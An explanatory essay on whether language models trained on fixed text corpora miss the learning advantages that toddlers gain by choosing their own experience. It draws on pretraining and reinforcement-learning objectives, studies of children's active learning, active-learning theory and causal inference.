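# Whether training on fixed corpora forfeits the advantage of self-selected experience

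## What is training on a fixed corpus, and what would self-selected experience be?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their knowledge by predicting text from a fixed corpus, which people choose before training starts and the model cannot change. A toddler, by contrast, picks up a new toy, drops it and asks what it is, and each action determines what the toddler sees or hears next. Researchers disagree about how much this difference matters. Some think a learner with no say in its data misses something that no amount of text can supply. Others reply that a large enough corpus contains whatever the learner would have looked for, or that the later stages of training already let models learn from experience they generate themselves.

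In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue that AI systems lack a toddler's ability to choose how to learn. Given a new toy, a child may try things at random, copy another child, follow an adult's instructions or stop and imagine what the toy could do, and switches between these modes without help. In machine learning, each mode has its own subfield and training recipe, and engineers decide which recipe to run when. Dupoux and colleagues conclude that AI developers have outsourced learning to human experts. They propose a controller to route data between a component that learns by watching and one that learns by acting. They call this design a blueprint and report no trained system, so although their diagnosis carries weight, the paper offers little evidence that the controller would work.

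### Pretraining, step by step

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest phase of a language model's training. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The list used by the Chinese developer DeepSeek has about 128,000 entries, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its technical report on the models of that name. The model starts with random parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. It reads a stretch of tokens and gives every entry on the list a probability of coming next. The training program then calculates the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.11 if that probability was 90 per cent and 4.6 if it was 1 per cent. An optimiser adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and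 the process repeats with the next batch of text. A batch for the larger DeepSeek-V4 model holds up to 94 million tokens.

In training on a fixed corpus, the model's guess does not affect the text it sees next. Suppose the text runs "the cat sat on the sofa" and the model had put most of its probability on "mat". Training adjusts the parameters, and the model then predicts the word after "sofa". It never sees what would have followed "mat". *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) describes the pretrained model as a passive observer because its outputs do not feed back into its inputs, so it has no incentive to model the consequences of what it produces.

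The formula shows the same thing. In notation close to that of *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), pretraining minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $x$ for a document of $T$ tokens, $x_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$, and $\mathcal{D}$ for the corpus. The parameters appear only inside the logarithm. The sampling subscript, $x \sim \mathcal{D}$, does not contain $\theta$, so the distribution of training documents stays the same however the model changes.

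Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, take the loss apart a little further:

$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\mathcal{D}} \,\|\, p_\theta) + H(p_{\mathcal{D}})$$

The first term measures how far the model's distribution over texts is from the corpus's. The second is the entropy of the corpus, its built-in unpredictability, which training cannot reduce. Pretraining can only shrink the first term by making the model resemble its corpus. A fact or skill that is absent from the corpus contributes nothing to the loss, and the model has no way to seek it out. Sampling also does not adjust to the model's progress, so a page the model could already recite comes up as often as one it predicts badly. The familiar page changes the model less, since a loss near zero leaves little to correct, but it takes the same computing time.

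### Data that depend on the learner

Now take a learner that acts. At each step it is in some state $s_t$ and picks an action $a_t$, and the world moves to a new state. The rule by which it picks is its policy, $\pi$. A reward is a number that scores the result, and reinforcement learning (RL) is learning by trial and error from such a signal. In the standard formulation, which Dupoux and colleagues also use, the agent looks for the policy that maximises

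$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim (\pi, M)}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T\right]$$

where $M$ stands for the workings of the world, $\tau$ for the run of states and actions that results when the policy meets that world, and $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$. The factor $\gamma$, a number below one, makes later rewards count for less. There is no corpus in this expression. The expectation runs over the states to which the policy leads, so a child who stops throwing a spoon and starts banging it on the table has a different data set from that moment on.

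For a language model the policy is the model itself and the action is a token or a whole answer. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, give an objective for this case that amounts to

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

with $x$ a prompt, $y$ the model's answer and $r$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. This time $\theta$ sits in the subscript. Each update to the parameters changes the distribution of the answers from which the next update will learn. The prompts, though, still come from $\rho$, and people fix $\rho$.

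On-policy data is text that the model in training has just generated, while off-policy data is text from any other source, such as a human author or another model. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the American AI company Thinking Machines, compares learning from each to a way of learning chess. On-policy reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach. You face positions that your own play leads to, but you find out only at the end whether you won, and not which move decided the game. Off-policy learning is like watching a grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but respond to positions that a novice will rarely reach.

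Song and colleagues show that pretraining and RL can use the same learning rule on text from different sources. In one RL method, MaxRL, each update is exactly a log-loss update on the model's own correct answers, with those answers treated as fixed during the update. The older and more common REINFORCE rule has the same target but gives more weight to prompts that the model already tends to solve. Song and colleagues also trained a model of 124 million parameters on reasoning puzzles in this way, mixing corpus text and self-generated answers instead of using them in sequence, as is usual, and got higher accuracy for the same total computation. That result may or may not hold for a model a thousand times larger. The derivation, which does not depend on size, matters more here because it lets us ask what self-generated data are worth without attributing their effect to a special algorithm.

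A learner that produces its own data can end up with less varied data than it started with, which cannot happen with a fixed corpus. Huang and colleagues call a training method iterative when its target depends on the current model, as it does in RL. They study a model that repeatedly samples its own answers and trains on them with no preference among them. Its parameters stay the same on average, but under a mild condition on the updates, the expected entropy of its answers falls because sampling noise accumulates from step to step.

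### Four choices that usually come together

"Choosing one's data" covers several things that a toddler does all at once and that an experiment can pull apart.

A learner that selects its own experience can choose which example comes next. Infants look longer at faces than at most other things, so they get many faces to learn from. The closest counterpart in machines is active learning, in which an algorithm picks which examples to have labelled. Pretraining has no such step, and Dupoux and colleagues list its absence among the main limits of learning by observation.

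Whether an example helps may also depend on what the learner already knows when it arrives. Dupoux and colleagues cite work in which infants attended most to visual sequences of intermediate complexity, which in effect gives them a curriculum that changes as they learn. Language models can have a curriculum too. DeepSeek began training with sequences of about 4,000 tokens and lengthened them in stages to a million. But those changes followed a schedule, whereas a child's attention shifts when the child has learned something.

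Self-selected experience can also include intervention, which means setting a variable oneself instead of only observing its value. A child may notice that the hall lamp is on whenever her father is home. Watching for another month will not tell her whether he causes the light or merely comes home after dark. Flicking the switch settles part of the question, because her hand changed the setting, not anything that normally goes with the light. Learners who only observe have trouble telling correlation from causation, which is the most principled objection to passive data.

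Last, someone has to decide what the learning is for. The toddler who wants the lid off the jar sets the task herself and knows when she has succeeded. In RL, a designer usually specifies the reward, though researchers have built agents that reward themselves for novelty or for their own prediction errors. In Song and colleagues' objective, both the prompts and the test of correctness come from outside the learner.

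A learner can make some of these choices without making the others. A student who decides the order of the books on a compulsory reading list controls only timing. Someone following links through an encyclopaedia selects every page but doesn't intervene on anything the pages describe. A laboratory technician intervenes all day, but to answer other people's questions. If learners who choose do better than learners who don't, the advantage might come from any of the four choices, so the following sections test them separately.

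### How developers build a model in 2026

Pretraining is only the first stage of training a model. The best-documented example is Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released with its data, code and intermediate versions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code, then a "midtraining" phase on 100 billion tokens richer in mathematics, code and question answering, then a shorter phase on long documents. This produces a base model, which continues text well but follows instructions badly. In post-training, the developers fine-tune the base model on demonstrations of good answers, tune it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finish with RL. The RL reward may reflect human preferences, or it may be a verifiable reward, which comes from an automatic check such as a unit test or a comparison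 with a known answer.

DeepSeek-V4's training partly follows the same order. DeepSeek pretrained the smaller model on 32 trillion tokens and the larger on 33 trillion, then trained separate specialists in mathematics, coding, agent tasks and other domains, each by fine-tuning and then RL. It merged the specialists by on-policy distillation, in which a single student model writes its own answers and more than ten specialist teachers supply the probabilities they would have given to each token. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 briefly describes a similar order, with training on public web data, public and private datasets and text generated by other models, followed by post-training.

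| Phase | Source of the text the model learns from | Does that text change as the model changes? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and midtraining | Human authors, and other models | No |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | Human or machine demonstrators | No |
| Preference tuning on stored pairs | Answers collected beforehand | No |
| On-policy distillation | The model itself, with a teacher's probabilities | Yes |
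| Reinforcement learning | The model itself, with a reward | Yes |

"Passive" is thus a fair description of pretraining but fits the whole system poorly, to a degree that depends on the model. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, pretraining and midtraining took about 47 of the 56 days between the start of training and the evaluation of the first reasoning model. Post-training took about nine days, including five of RL, and the team later ran RL for another 21 days on fewer processors. The imbalance is greater when counted in tokens. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 45 billion for the post-training of the Olmo 3 family, less than one per cent of the pretraining figure. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a commercial shift from scaling up pretraining, which it dates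 to 2018–2023, towards large amounts of RL on top of a pretrained model. According to the newsletter post *Model Drop* (2026), the software company Cursor took the base model for its coding model Composer 2.5 from another developer and used 85 per cent of the total compute on its own post-training and RL. The share for RL alone must be smaller, but the model's training was not entirely passive.

G. and Lindsey also measured an effect of post-training by comparing how confidently models continue their own text and text by other models. The base version of Olmo 3 showed essentially no difference. A gap appeared after fine-tuning on demonstrations, but only when the text was in the assistant's turn of a conversation. Preference tuning extended the gap to other formats, and RL widened it. The gap opened during the first two stages, which use off-policy data. This is evidence against the explanation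 that it comes from the model acting and seeing the results. G. and Lindsey suggest that the gap may come from how people select the data, or from training the model only on the assistant's words, as post-training usually does.

People start selecting data much earlier than that. The Olmo team collected a pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens, worked out which sources deserved more weight, and drew its training mix accordingly. DeepSeek filtered out templated and machine-generated web pages. A fixed corpus is therefore highly selected, but the learner does none of the selecting. Ettinger and colleagues trained small models on candidate data and used their scores to adjust the mix before training the large model. The choice of data does then respond to what a model can and cannot do, but only through a different, smaller model, a set of benchmarks and a team of engineers, whereas the toddler with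 the toy reacts to her own surprise within seconds.

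## What do children gain by choosing their own data?

The best-known case for the child's way of learning comes from Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley. In the 2023 paper *Transmission versus truth, imitation versus innovation*, she, Yiu and Kosoy distinguish between passing on what people already know and finding out what is true. Gopnik classes language models with writing, printing and libraries, as technologies for passing on knowledge. She compares such a model to the folktale soup that travellers claim to make from stones while the villagers supply the carrots, onions and chicken. Children imitate too, but they also try things out, change their minds when something fails, and so discover things that nobody has told them.

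At an event that the John Templeton Foundation supported and wrote up, Gopnik said she would reconsider if a system could explore the external world on its own and "change what it thought based on its exploration". She said that would be more like the intelligence of a two-year-old.

Laura Schulz, who studies early childhood learning at MIT, emphasizes goals. Babies choose what to look at and when to look away, and as soon as they can act they pursue problems of their own. Every day, children do things nobody told them to do, such as putting clothespins on a cat or leaving Play-Doh under the couch to catch a velociraptor, she told a symposium that MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reported on in 2025. Together, the two arguments imply that a child's data answer the question she has at that moment, because she picks a problem, acts on it, sees what happens and revises her beliefs, while a corpus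 holds the results of inquiries by people who had other questions.

### The claim about models has aged

According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, But Not Innovation*, Yiu said in 2023 that language models could summarise conventional wisdom but could not "expand, create, change, abandon, evaluate, and improve on" it as a young human can. The subtitle of Yiu's paper included the qualifier "(yet)". Much of the evidence came from the blicket detector, a machine that lights up when the right objects, called blickets, are placed on it. The learner has to work out which objects matter and by what rule. Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) recount in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* that GPT-3 and PaLM, two early language models, could not infer the causal structure from observations.

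OpenAI's GPT-5 can do the task while choosing its own tests. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, which Gopnik co-wrote, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave six models a version with four objects, two of which activated the machine. Either object was enough under a disjunctive rule, while a conjunctive rule required both. Since any subset of the four objects could be the right one under either rule, there were 32 hypotheses. GPT-5 identified both the objects and the rule in all 24 disjunctive trials and in 22 of 24 conjunctive ones. Among adults who chose their own tests, 48 of 51 solved the disjunctive version and 34 of 51 the conjunctive one. Other models did far worse on conjunctive rules, with o4-mini solving six trials and DeepSeek's chat model one.

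Samiei and colleagues conclude that models often explore less efficiently than people, but GPT-5 was less efficient only than the best people. In the conjunctive trials it solved, it averaged 10.4 tests, compared with 11.2 for the successful adults and 8.5 for the six top performers.

A stricter version of Gopnik's objection is that the 32 hypotheses never change, whereas a child may have to think of a possibility that was not on the list. Alderete and colleagues tested this by changing the machine's rule partway through. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model than the Claude systems described above, with and without extra software. One component of the software gave the model a structured plan of exploration, and another checked for signs that the current hypotheses no longer fitted. Both helped, in different ways. But the designers had written the possible surprises in advance, including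 "the causal rule has changed", and the software alerted the model when it detected one, so the new idea came from the designers. The experiment does not show how a current model would do without such help.

Yiu's sentence is therefore out of date as a general claim about what language models cannot do. GPT-5 evaluates hypotheses and abandons the ones its own experiments refute. It still falls short of Gopnik's test, because the detector was a text simulation and the model's parameters did not change, so whatever GPT-5 worked out about the detector lasted only as long as the conversation. But GPT-5 learned mostly from other people's text and somehow acquired the ability to choose informative experiments. This suggests that a learner may not need to choose its data throughout training in order to choose well afterwards.

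### Where a gain could come from

Psychologists have proposed three ways in which choosing could help a child learn.

Most obviously, a child who chooses her own data can skip what she already knows and attend to what she doesn't. This involves two of the four choices distinguished earlier: which example comes next and how well it suits the learner's present knowledge. The benefit comes from the data, so a parent who knew exactly what the child was unsure of could, in principle, provide it by supplying the same examples.

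Choosing can also give access to information that observation does not contain. This is the benefit of intervention, as with the hall lamp.

The remaining proposal is that deciding what to study may help a child encode the material in memory, by making her more alert or making her think harder about how the pieces fit together. Because this benefit comes from the act of deciding, she should still have an advantage over a passive child who sees identical material. Of the four choices, control over timing is the closest to this proposal. None of the three proposals has much to do with the last choice, setting the goal, which Schulz stresses.

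Psychologists use a yoked design to separate the effects of better data from those of better encoding. In this design, a passive learner receives exactly the data that an active partner chose. If the active child still learns more, better data cannot be the whole explanation. A weakness of this comparison is that the active child may choose an example to test her own hunch, and the same example will be less useful to a partner with a different hunch.

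### What happened when children chose

In *Children Learn Better When They Select Their Own Data*, Sim, Tanner and colleagues tested 64 seven-year-olds on a row of 13 worms arranged by size. Small worms lived in one house and large worms in another, and each child had to find the dividing line. In each of four rounds, half the children picked two worms to learn about, and the other half saw two random ones. Then all the children sorted the 13 worms into the two houses.

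The children who chose their own worms chose sensibly, picking ones closer and closer to the dividing line. Yet across the four rounds they sorted 93.5 per cent of the worms correctly, against 92.4 per cent for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They pulled ahead only in the last round, with 98.6 per cent against 95.4, a difference of less than half a worm per child. Sim and colleagues consider the last round the fairer measure, since the average includes guesses the children made when they knew almost nothing. They also admit that the task may have been too easy to show a large difference. Even so, the paper's title overstates the results. The two groups also saw different worms, so any advantage could come entirely from better data.

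*Active sampling helps children learn new words by tuning their curriculum* reports two yoked experiments on word learning with 303 children, mostly aged three to five. In the first, children who chose which unfamiliar words to hear learned no more than children who passively heard the same words. In the second, children learned more when the input suited their past experience, whether they or another child with the same experience had selected it.

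*Seeking new words* (Zettersten, 2020), a doctoral dissertation, appears to contain an earlier report of the second experiment, with 231 of these children. Each child saw four alien creatures on a tablet and heard one named five times, another twice, another once and the last never. Children in the active group then chose between pairs of creatures to hear one named, and they picked the less familiar one about 61 per cent of the time. One passive group had the same early experience as their active partners, while a second had different early experience, so their partners' choices suited them less well. A programming error caused this mismatch, and Zettersten kept the data because they turned out to be useful.

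In the first half of the experiment, the active children got 84.9 per cent of the test questions right, the matched passive children 81.8 and the mismatched ones 78.2. Only the difference between the active and mismatched children was statistically significant, and it disappeared in the second half. Children who picked unfamiliar words more consistently did not learn more; the correlation was almost exactly zero. These results give only modest support to the plausible idea that the fit of the data matters more than who picks them, and Zettersten asks for a replication.

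Samiei and colleagues found a much larger gap when they yoked adults. With the conjunctive rule, 69 per cent of the adults who ran their own tests identified exactly the right objects, against 45 per cent of those who watched the same tests. In a third group, people proposed tests but then saw the results of someone else's, and only 12 per cent succeeded. Planning a test evidently does little good if the result comes from a different one. This pattern fits Zettersten's explanation for the smaller effect in his own study. Two adults working out a hidden rule may have quite different theories, while two children who have heard the same names the same number of times have much the same gaps in their knowledge.

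Younger children show no benefit from choice either, at least for words. In *No Evidence for Curiosity‐Driven Information Selection Advantage in Infants' Novel Word Learning*, Bazhydai, Wong and colleagues (2025) let infants of 20 to 23 months select what to hear about by looking at it. The infants learned new words with or without the choice, and choosing gave them no advantage, according to Lancaster University's *New paper on curiosity and word learning in infants*.

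The clearest gain from choice itself is in memory. In *Active control of study leads to improved recognition memory in children* (2016), children aged six to eight studied a set of objects on an iPad. They controlled the order and pace for half of the objects and watched a replay of another child's choices for the other half. They later recognised more of the objects they had controlled, and the advantage was still present a week later. Some of the benefit could come from studying at a pace that suited them, since the replay followed another child's timing. Even so, the finding supports the encoding proposal better than anything in the word-learning studies does.

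Some children would also rather not choose. In *Children show improved learning of information sampled in their preferred manner*, Sia, Mundry and Mani (2025) tested 53 children averaging just over two and a half years old and 51 six-year-olds. On three trials, each child decided whether to pick the object that the tablet would name or let the computer pick. On three more, the experimenters decided who would pick. When children were free to decide, those who seldom chose to pick learned better from the computer's selections than from their own. When the experimenters decided, the children's preference made no detectable difference to their learning.

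Sia and colleagues suggest that a sense of control helps, even when a child uses it to let the computer choose. The evidence is weak, because three taps are a crude measure of preference and a child who left all three trials to the computer had no self-chosen words in that block for comparison. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that selecting one's own examples is always the better way to learn.

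### Other reasons why children learn so much

Even if the effects had been large, a ten-minute game would not show that choice explains how a child learns a language, and a good deal of physics and psychology, in a few years. Small gains might add up over thousands of hours, or a child might get the same benefit from whatever happens around her. Schulz considers the choice of problem most important, but an adult set the problem in every experiment, whether it was getting the worms home or learning the aliens' names. The experiments are therefore not evidence for or against the idea that children learn more from problems they invent.

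Children may learn efficiently because of what they bring to the data. At the same MIT symposium, the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum argued that humans are intelligent about simple things from the start and build on that. His colleague Jacob Andreas pointed to evolution, which has prepared infants for general problems of reasoning and learning that have little to do with language. If so, an infant with less control over her experience would keep much of her advantage over a language model. This explanation overlaps with the one based on choosing data, since curiosity may be part of what infants inherit. But it has a different implication for machines, because letting a model choose its data would not give it an infant's starting point.

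Other people also do much of the choosing. *Toddlers Learn with Facilitated Play, Not Free Play* (Sim and Xu, 2015) found that 19-month-olds worked out a general causal rule when an adult guided their play, but not when they played freely. *When our powers combine* (Zettersten and Lew-Williams) reports that parents spontaneously steer children towards unfamiliar words, which children do not reliably seek out until they are nearly five. In the same project, though, children learned best when they made the choices. Both can contribute to the same lesson, as when an infant points at an owl in a picture book and a parent says "owl".

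The kind of input may matter as well. A girl who shakes a rattle sees it, hears it and feels its weight. If her brother shakes it, she still sees and hears it, but she can't feel its weight or control how it moves. A model trained on text gets none of this. Ev Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at MIT, finds that the brain's language areas show little activity during many kinds of thinking, and that people with severe aphasia, who have lost much of their language, can still reason logically. If she is right, text may be a poor record of some of what children learn, no matter who selects the text.

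Comparing a toddler with a language model changes all of these things at once. Zettersten opens his dissertation with a thought experiment that would change only one. Two children know the world only through a screen, and one can control what appears on it while the other can only watch. Nobody could run this experiment on children, but Richard Held and Alan Hein ran a similar one on kittens in 1963.

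## How much can choosing data help in principle?

Alertness, memory and motivation affect how well a child or a kitten learns. Learning theory, the mathematical study of how much data a task requires, leaves these factors out and assumes that learners make the best possible use of whatever data they receive. If a learner that chooses its examples still needs fewer of them, the difference must come from the examples themselves.

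### Finding a threshold

Suppose each number between 0 and 1 is labelled 0 if it is below an unknown threshold $\theta$, and 1 otherwise. The learner has to locate $\theta$ to within $\varepsilon$. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) works through this problem for $\varepsilon = 0.001$.

A passive learner receives numbers drawn at random, with their labels. After $n$ of them the average spacing is $1/n$, and the threshold could lie anywhere between the highest number labelled 0 and the lowest labelled 1. Narrowing that gap to 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 labels. An active learner asks about 0.5 first. If the label is 1, the threshold is no higher than 0.5, so it asks about 0.25, and so on. Each answer halves the remaining interval, so the learner needs

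$$2^{-n} \le \varepsilon, \quad\text{that is,}\quad n \ge \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$$

Ten questions are enough, because $2^{10}$ is 1,024. To halve the error again, the active learner needs one more label, while the passive learner needs to roughly double the number it has.

The seven-year-olds who sorted worms faced the same problem on a small scale. Binary search would find the dividing line among 13 worms in at most four questions, and every child saw eight worms, so choosing could help only a little.

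An active learner needs fewer labels, but it may still have to look at about $1/\varepsilon$ unlabelled examples to find the ones worth labelling. This tradeoff is worthwhile for X-rays, because the images are cheap and a radiologist's opinion is expensive. In pretraining, the "label" is the next token, which is already in the text, so a language model that chose its data could save computing time but not labelling costs.

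A teacher who knows the threshold can do better than binary search by showing the learner two numbers, one just below the threshold and one just above. Two are enough however small $\varepsilon$ is. A well-informed teacher therefore beats self-selection, although Zhu and colleagues point out that the teacher also has to know how the learner draws conclusions from examples.

### Targets that are hard to find

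Binary search works because every answer rules out half of the remaining possibilities. Dasgupta (2005), in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, showed that a small change to the problem can remove this property. Suppose the numbers between two unknown points $a$ and $b$ have the label 1, and all others have the label 0. If we divide the line into $1/\varepsilon$ stretches of equal probability, and the interval is one of them, a label of 0 rules out only the stretch it came from. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ there are 1,000 stretches, and a learner has to try about 500 for an even chance of finding the right one.

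Dasgupta's general result assumes that some hypothesis in the class fits the true labels perfectly. It applies to a hypothesis $h_0$ and $N$ alternatives that each disagree with $h_0$ on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data, where no two alternatives disagree with $h_0$ on the same example. Any active learner that achieves error of at most $\varepsilon$ whichever of these hypotheses is correct needs at least $N$ labels for some of them, no matter how many unlabelled examples it has. For intervals, $N$ is about $1/\varepsilon$, so choosing which examples to label gains nothing in the worst case.

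Other intervals are easy. If the interval covers a fraction $w$ of the line, about $1/w$ random questions find a point inside it, and two binary searches then locate its ends. An interval that covers a fifth of the line takes roughly five random questions, plus twenty more to locate the ends. One that covers 0.2 per cent takes about 500 random questions to find the first point inside it.

Later theorems are more favorable to active learning. *Activized Learning* (Hanneke, 2012) shows that, without noise, any passive algorithm for a class of finite VC dimension can be turned into an active one that eventually needs fewer labels for every nontrivial target. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the hypotheses in a class can label in every possible way. *The true sample complexity of active learning* shows that the improvement is often exponential. These results are consistent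 with Dasgupta's because his difficult intervals shrink as $\varepsilon$ does. If the interval instead stays fixed while the required accuracy increases, the number of labels needed to find it does not grow. That number can still be too large for a learner with few labels who is looking for something rare.

How much choosing data helps also depends on whether the learner can only pick from a pool of existing examples or can make up its own. Wang and Dughmi (2026) compare the two in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*. The table shows how the number of labels needed grows for noise-free data under the least favourable distribution.

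| What the learner has to find | Random examples | Choice from a pool | Made-up examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threshold on a line | $1/\varepsilon$ | $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| A straight boundary in a plane | $1/\varepsilon$ | $1/\varepsilon$ | $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| An interval on a line | $1/\varepsilon$ | $1/\varepsilon$ | $1/\varepsilon$ |

In the middle row, if all the points in the pool lie on a curve, a straight line can separate any single point from the rest, so the learner may have to check them one by one. A learner that can ask about points off the curve can trace the line itself, which is closer to running an experiment than to picking from a list. Researchers have long been wary of this method because it can produce examples that nobody can interpret.

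When data has many dimensions, experiments can have a large advantage. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2025) studies how to learn a flat boundary through normally distributed data in $d$ dimensions, where a fraction $p$ of the data lies on the smaller side. A learner that can only query labels from a pool of reasonable size does hardly better than a passive one, and needs about $d/\varepsilon$ labels to reach error $\varepsilon$ when $p$ is close to $\varepsilon$. Finding each rare example takes about $1/p$ queries, and finding one barely helps the learner find the next. A learner that makes up its own examples needs those $1/p$ queries only once. After that, the number of queries it needs grows in proportion to $d$ and only slowly with the required accuracy.

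The learner can skip even that one-time search if someone gives it a few examples from the rare side, which Diakonikolas and colleagues suggest taking from existing data sets. So a fixed corpus and self-selected experience can complement each other. The corpus supplies a case that the learner would have taken a long time to find, and the learner asks its own questions to establish how far that case extends.

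### Unreliable answers

So far we have assumed that every answer is correct, but binary search still works with mild noise. If each answer has a one in ten chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the learner can ask each of its ten questions nine times and take the majority answer. With these ninety labels, it locates the threshold to within 0.001 more than 99 per cent of the time.

Errors that cluster in the wrong places are far more damaging. Let $\eta$ be the error rate of the best hypothesis in the class, and let $\varepsilon$ now stand for how much worse than that the learner may do. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, recount a theorem that Matti Kääriäinen proved in 2006. For any class of hypotheses and any $\eta > \varepsilon > 0$, there is a distribution of data on which an active learner must make on the order of

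$$\left(\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

queries if it is to reach an error of at most $\eta + \varepsilon$ with a probability above one half. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, that is about 10,000 queries, ignoring constant factors. Beygelzimer and colleagues strengthened the bound to $d\eta^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $d$ is the VC dimension. Their version requires $d$ to be finite and greater than 1, and $2\varepsilon \le \eta \le 1/4$.

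Their proof shows why choosing stops helping. They place most of the probability on one point whose label is obvious. At the remaining points the label is close to a coin toss, with a slight bias that the learner has to detect. With the numbers above, the bias is about 51 to 49, and detecting its direction takes roughly 10,000 tosses. The active learner knows where to look, but it learns almost nothing from each label. It still does better than a passive learner, which wastes most of its labels on the obvious point. The corresponding passive bound is $d\eta/\varepsilon^2$, larger by a factor of $1/\eta$, or ten in this example.

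These are worst cases, and they require noise that is substantial relative to the accuracy sought. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) gives a logarithmic bound for thresholds when $\varepsilon$ is well above the noise rate. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) describes exponential savings as typical only of simple hypothesis classes with favourable noise, where no label is too close to a coin toss.

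In *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, Hanneke (2025) proved that active learning helps every class of hypotheses even when the labels are noisy, which had been unclear for two decades. The main term in the number of labels is always smaller than for passive learning, by a factor proportional to $\eta$. The guaranteed advantage is therefore a multiple, which is useful but much smaller than 1,000 against 10. Beygelzimer and colleagues' experiments with simple classifiers are consistent with this. Telling handwritten 3s from 5s took less than a third of the labels, and on five standard data sets their method used between 40 and 82 per cent of them, mostly with similar accuracy. With neural networks the savings are often harder to obtain.

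### What observation leaves open

All these results concern efficiency, since a passive learner will eventually learn the target if it receives enough labels. When the target is a causal relationship, though, a passive learner may never identify it, however much data it receives.

Imagine a toy with a red light and a green light. In 100 observations both are on 45 times, both are off 45 times, and only one is on in the other ten. Perhaps the red light drives the green one and the green one follows it 90 per cent of the time. Perhaps it is the other way round. The laws of probability allow either description of the same table:

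$$p(r, g) = p(r)\,p(g \mid r) = p(g)\,p(r \mid g)$$

A million more observations would make the table more precise, but it would still fit both accounts unless the learner can assume something more about how the lights work. If the learner instead forces the red light on, the green light will come on 90 per cent of the time, as before, if red drives green, but only 50 per cent of the time if green drives red, because forcing red then has no effect on green. Repeating this one intervention often enough to tell the two rates apart shows which light drives the other.

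This assumes that nothing else affects the lights. If a hidden timer drove both, forcing the red light would leave the green one at 50 per cent, just as it would if the green light drove the red one. To tell these two cases apart, the learner would have to force the green light as well.

The notation for forcing a variable to a value is $do(\cdot)$. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) explains it with a farmer's sprinkler. The season affects both how long the sprinkler runs and how much it rains. Suppose that half of all days fall in the dry season, that the sprinkler runs on 90 per cent of dry-season days and 10 per cent of other days, and that the chance of rain is 10 per cent in the dry season and 60 per cent outside it. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that it is probably the dry season, so the chance of rain is only 15 per cent. Turning the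 sprinkler on gives no information about the season, so the chance of rain stays at its average of 35 per cent. Mathematically, the action deletes the term that linked the sprinkler to the season and leaves the other terms unchanged.

With more variables, observation can determine some of the causal directions. If two things are unrelated to each other but both are related to a third, the third cannot be the cause of either, because a common cause would normally have made them correlated. The remaining directions have to be determined by experiment. *N − 1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2004) proves that claim for more than two variables when each experiment randomises at most one of them. The proof assumes perfect data and the usual conditions of no causal loops, no hidden common causes, and no influences that happen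 to cancel out exactly.

The same bound holds for a learner that picks each experiment after seeing the results of the previous one, so adapting gains nothing in the worst case. An unlucky learner may keep picking a variable that none of the remaining ones depend on, and each such experiment removes only that variable from the problem.

Randomising many variables at once helps much more. In a 2005 follow-up, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines showed that about $\log_2 N$ experiments are then enough, and in the worst case necessary. For example, 1,000 variables can each be assigned a different ten-digit binary number. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, the second randomises every variable whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so some experiment randomises one of them and not the other, which reveals the direction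 of any arrow between them. This takes ten experiments, compared with 999 when randomising one variable at a time, and the experimenter can write down the whole plan before starting.

Even experiments don't guarantee that we can identify a causal structure without substantive assumptions about it. In *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures*, Eberhardt constructs a case in which two causal structures remain indistinguishable after every possible experiment.

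### Does the learner have to intervene itself?

The dispute about passive training often conflates the claim that a learner needs data from interventions to find out what causes what with the claim that the learner must do the intervening itself. The mathematics supports the first claim, with the qualifications above, but not the second, because $p(g \mid do(r))$ does not depend on who sets $r$.

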